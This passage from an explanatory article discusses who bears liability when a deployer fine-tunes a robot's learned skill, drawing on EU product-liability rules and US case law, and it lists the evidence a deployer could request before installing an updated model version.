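| The maker sends an update that the manufacturer planned for | Stay with the manufacturer | The maker |
| The deployer fine-tunes with the maker's consent, and the change isn't substantial | Stay with the manufacturer | The maker, probably |
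| The deployer fine-tunes without consent, and the change isn't substantial | Stay with the manufacturer | Unclear |
| The deployer makes a substantial modification without the maker's consent | Pass to the deployer | The deployer, unless the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect |

The third case is difficult because the Council of the EU's text supports opposing arguments. Under one recital, companies that repair a product or carry out other operations on it without substantially modifying it should not be liable. Under another, an injured person should be able to claim from the manufacturer of a component that somebody added outside the product maker's control, if the component is itself a product. The EU's definition of a product includes software, and its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A worker's lawyer could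 therefore argue that the warehouse manufactured the fine-tuned skill. The robot's maker would argue that the defect arose outside its control, and the lawyer might answer that the maker could still send updates. No court has yet had the chance to settle this.

American courts have faced the same conflict with simpler machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand through it. New York's highest court decided in 1980 that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design defect, because the employer had substantially altered a safe product after the sale. The same court later held in *Liriano v. Hobart* that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of a foreseeable modification. A robot maker that offers fine-tuning tools can foresee that users will fine-tune its robots, so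 it should state which changes invalidate its test results.

Makers and deployers can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on limits in advance. The maker could let the deployer fine-tune a skill for new packaging if the gripper stays the same, require that the training data include some of the maker's old demonstrations, and supply the tests that every local version must pass. The deployer would keep the maker's version unchanged, to compare new versions against and to restore if needed. Such an agreement probably makes the maker liable for more accidents, since it has consented to the change, so it may reasonably charge for the agreement or ask to see the test results before the new version runs.

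### What a deployer could ask for before a swap

A deployer can't produce all the necessary evidence alone, but it can refuse to install a proposed skill update until parties able to supply the rest have done so.

| Evidence | Who can supply it | What the deployer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A code computed from the exact weights, the parent version, and the reason for the change | The maker or the model's host | The robot or host reports the same code after installation |
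| A description of the new data, training method, sensors and movement scale, and a list of skills that share the weights | The maker | Which other tasks need new trials |
| Hours worked elsewhere with these exact weights, with all incidents and withdrawals | The maker | Whether those sites have similar items and people nearby |
| End-to-end trials of every affected task, compared with the incumbent and a fixed reference | The maker in its laboratory, then the integrator or deployer on site | The number of trials, every failure, and the results for each group of items |
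| Measurements of force, speed, drops and the timing of hand-offs | The integrator, with separate sensors | Whether anything got worse while task success improved |
| A review of the risk assessment, with a written conclusion on whether the change is substantial | The integrator or an outside assessor | Whether the review covers the arm's new paths and loads |
| A test of the safety functions and action filter while the candidate runs | The integrator | Whether the limits hold and the robot still completes its work |
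| A rehearsed return to the incumbent | The maker provides the old version, and the deployer runs the rehearsal | How long it takes, and whether the other skills still work with it |
| A trial with the workers who share the space | The deployer and those workers | Whether somebody has answered their objections |

The EU's Machinery Regulation will help with some of these requests. It requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to provide this information in an easily accessible form. Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed. The Regulation doesn't entitle deployers to the training data or to results from other sites, so they need to ask for those before buying the robot, when they have the most bargaining power.

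A maker may have good commercial reasons not to show its training data to the deployer. It could instead let an outside assessor inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and report only what the deployer needs to know. Refusing to identify the weights is harder to justify, because the deployer then can't tell whether the robots beside its workers will run the version it tested.
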